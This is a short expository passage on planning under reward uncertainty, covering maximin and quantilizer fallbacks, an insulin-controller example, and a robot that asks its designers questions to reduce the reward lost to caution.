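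Worst-case planning also needs an acceptable fallback. The cautious boat still earns 5, and a quantilizer can fall back on what human traders already do. Doing nothing is not an acceptable fallback for an insulin controller, because going without insulin harms a patient who needs it. The designer would have to use a doctor's usual dosing instead.

Better information can reduce the reward lost to caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot unsure of its reward will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. If the boat's designers asked players about crashes and learned that crashes don't matter much, they could drop the hypothesis that they matter a lot. Maximin would then choose the fast policy, and the guaranteed reward would rise from 5 to 7.
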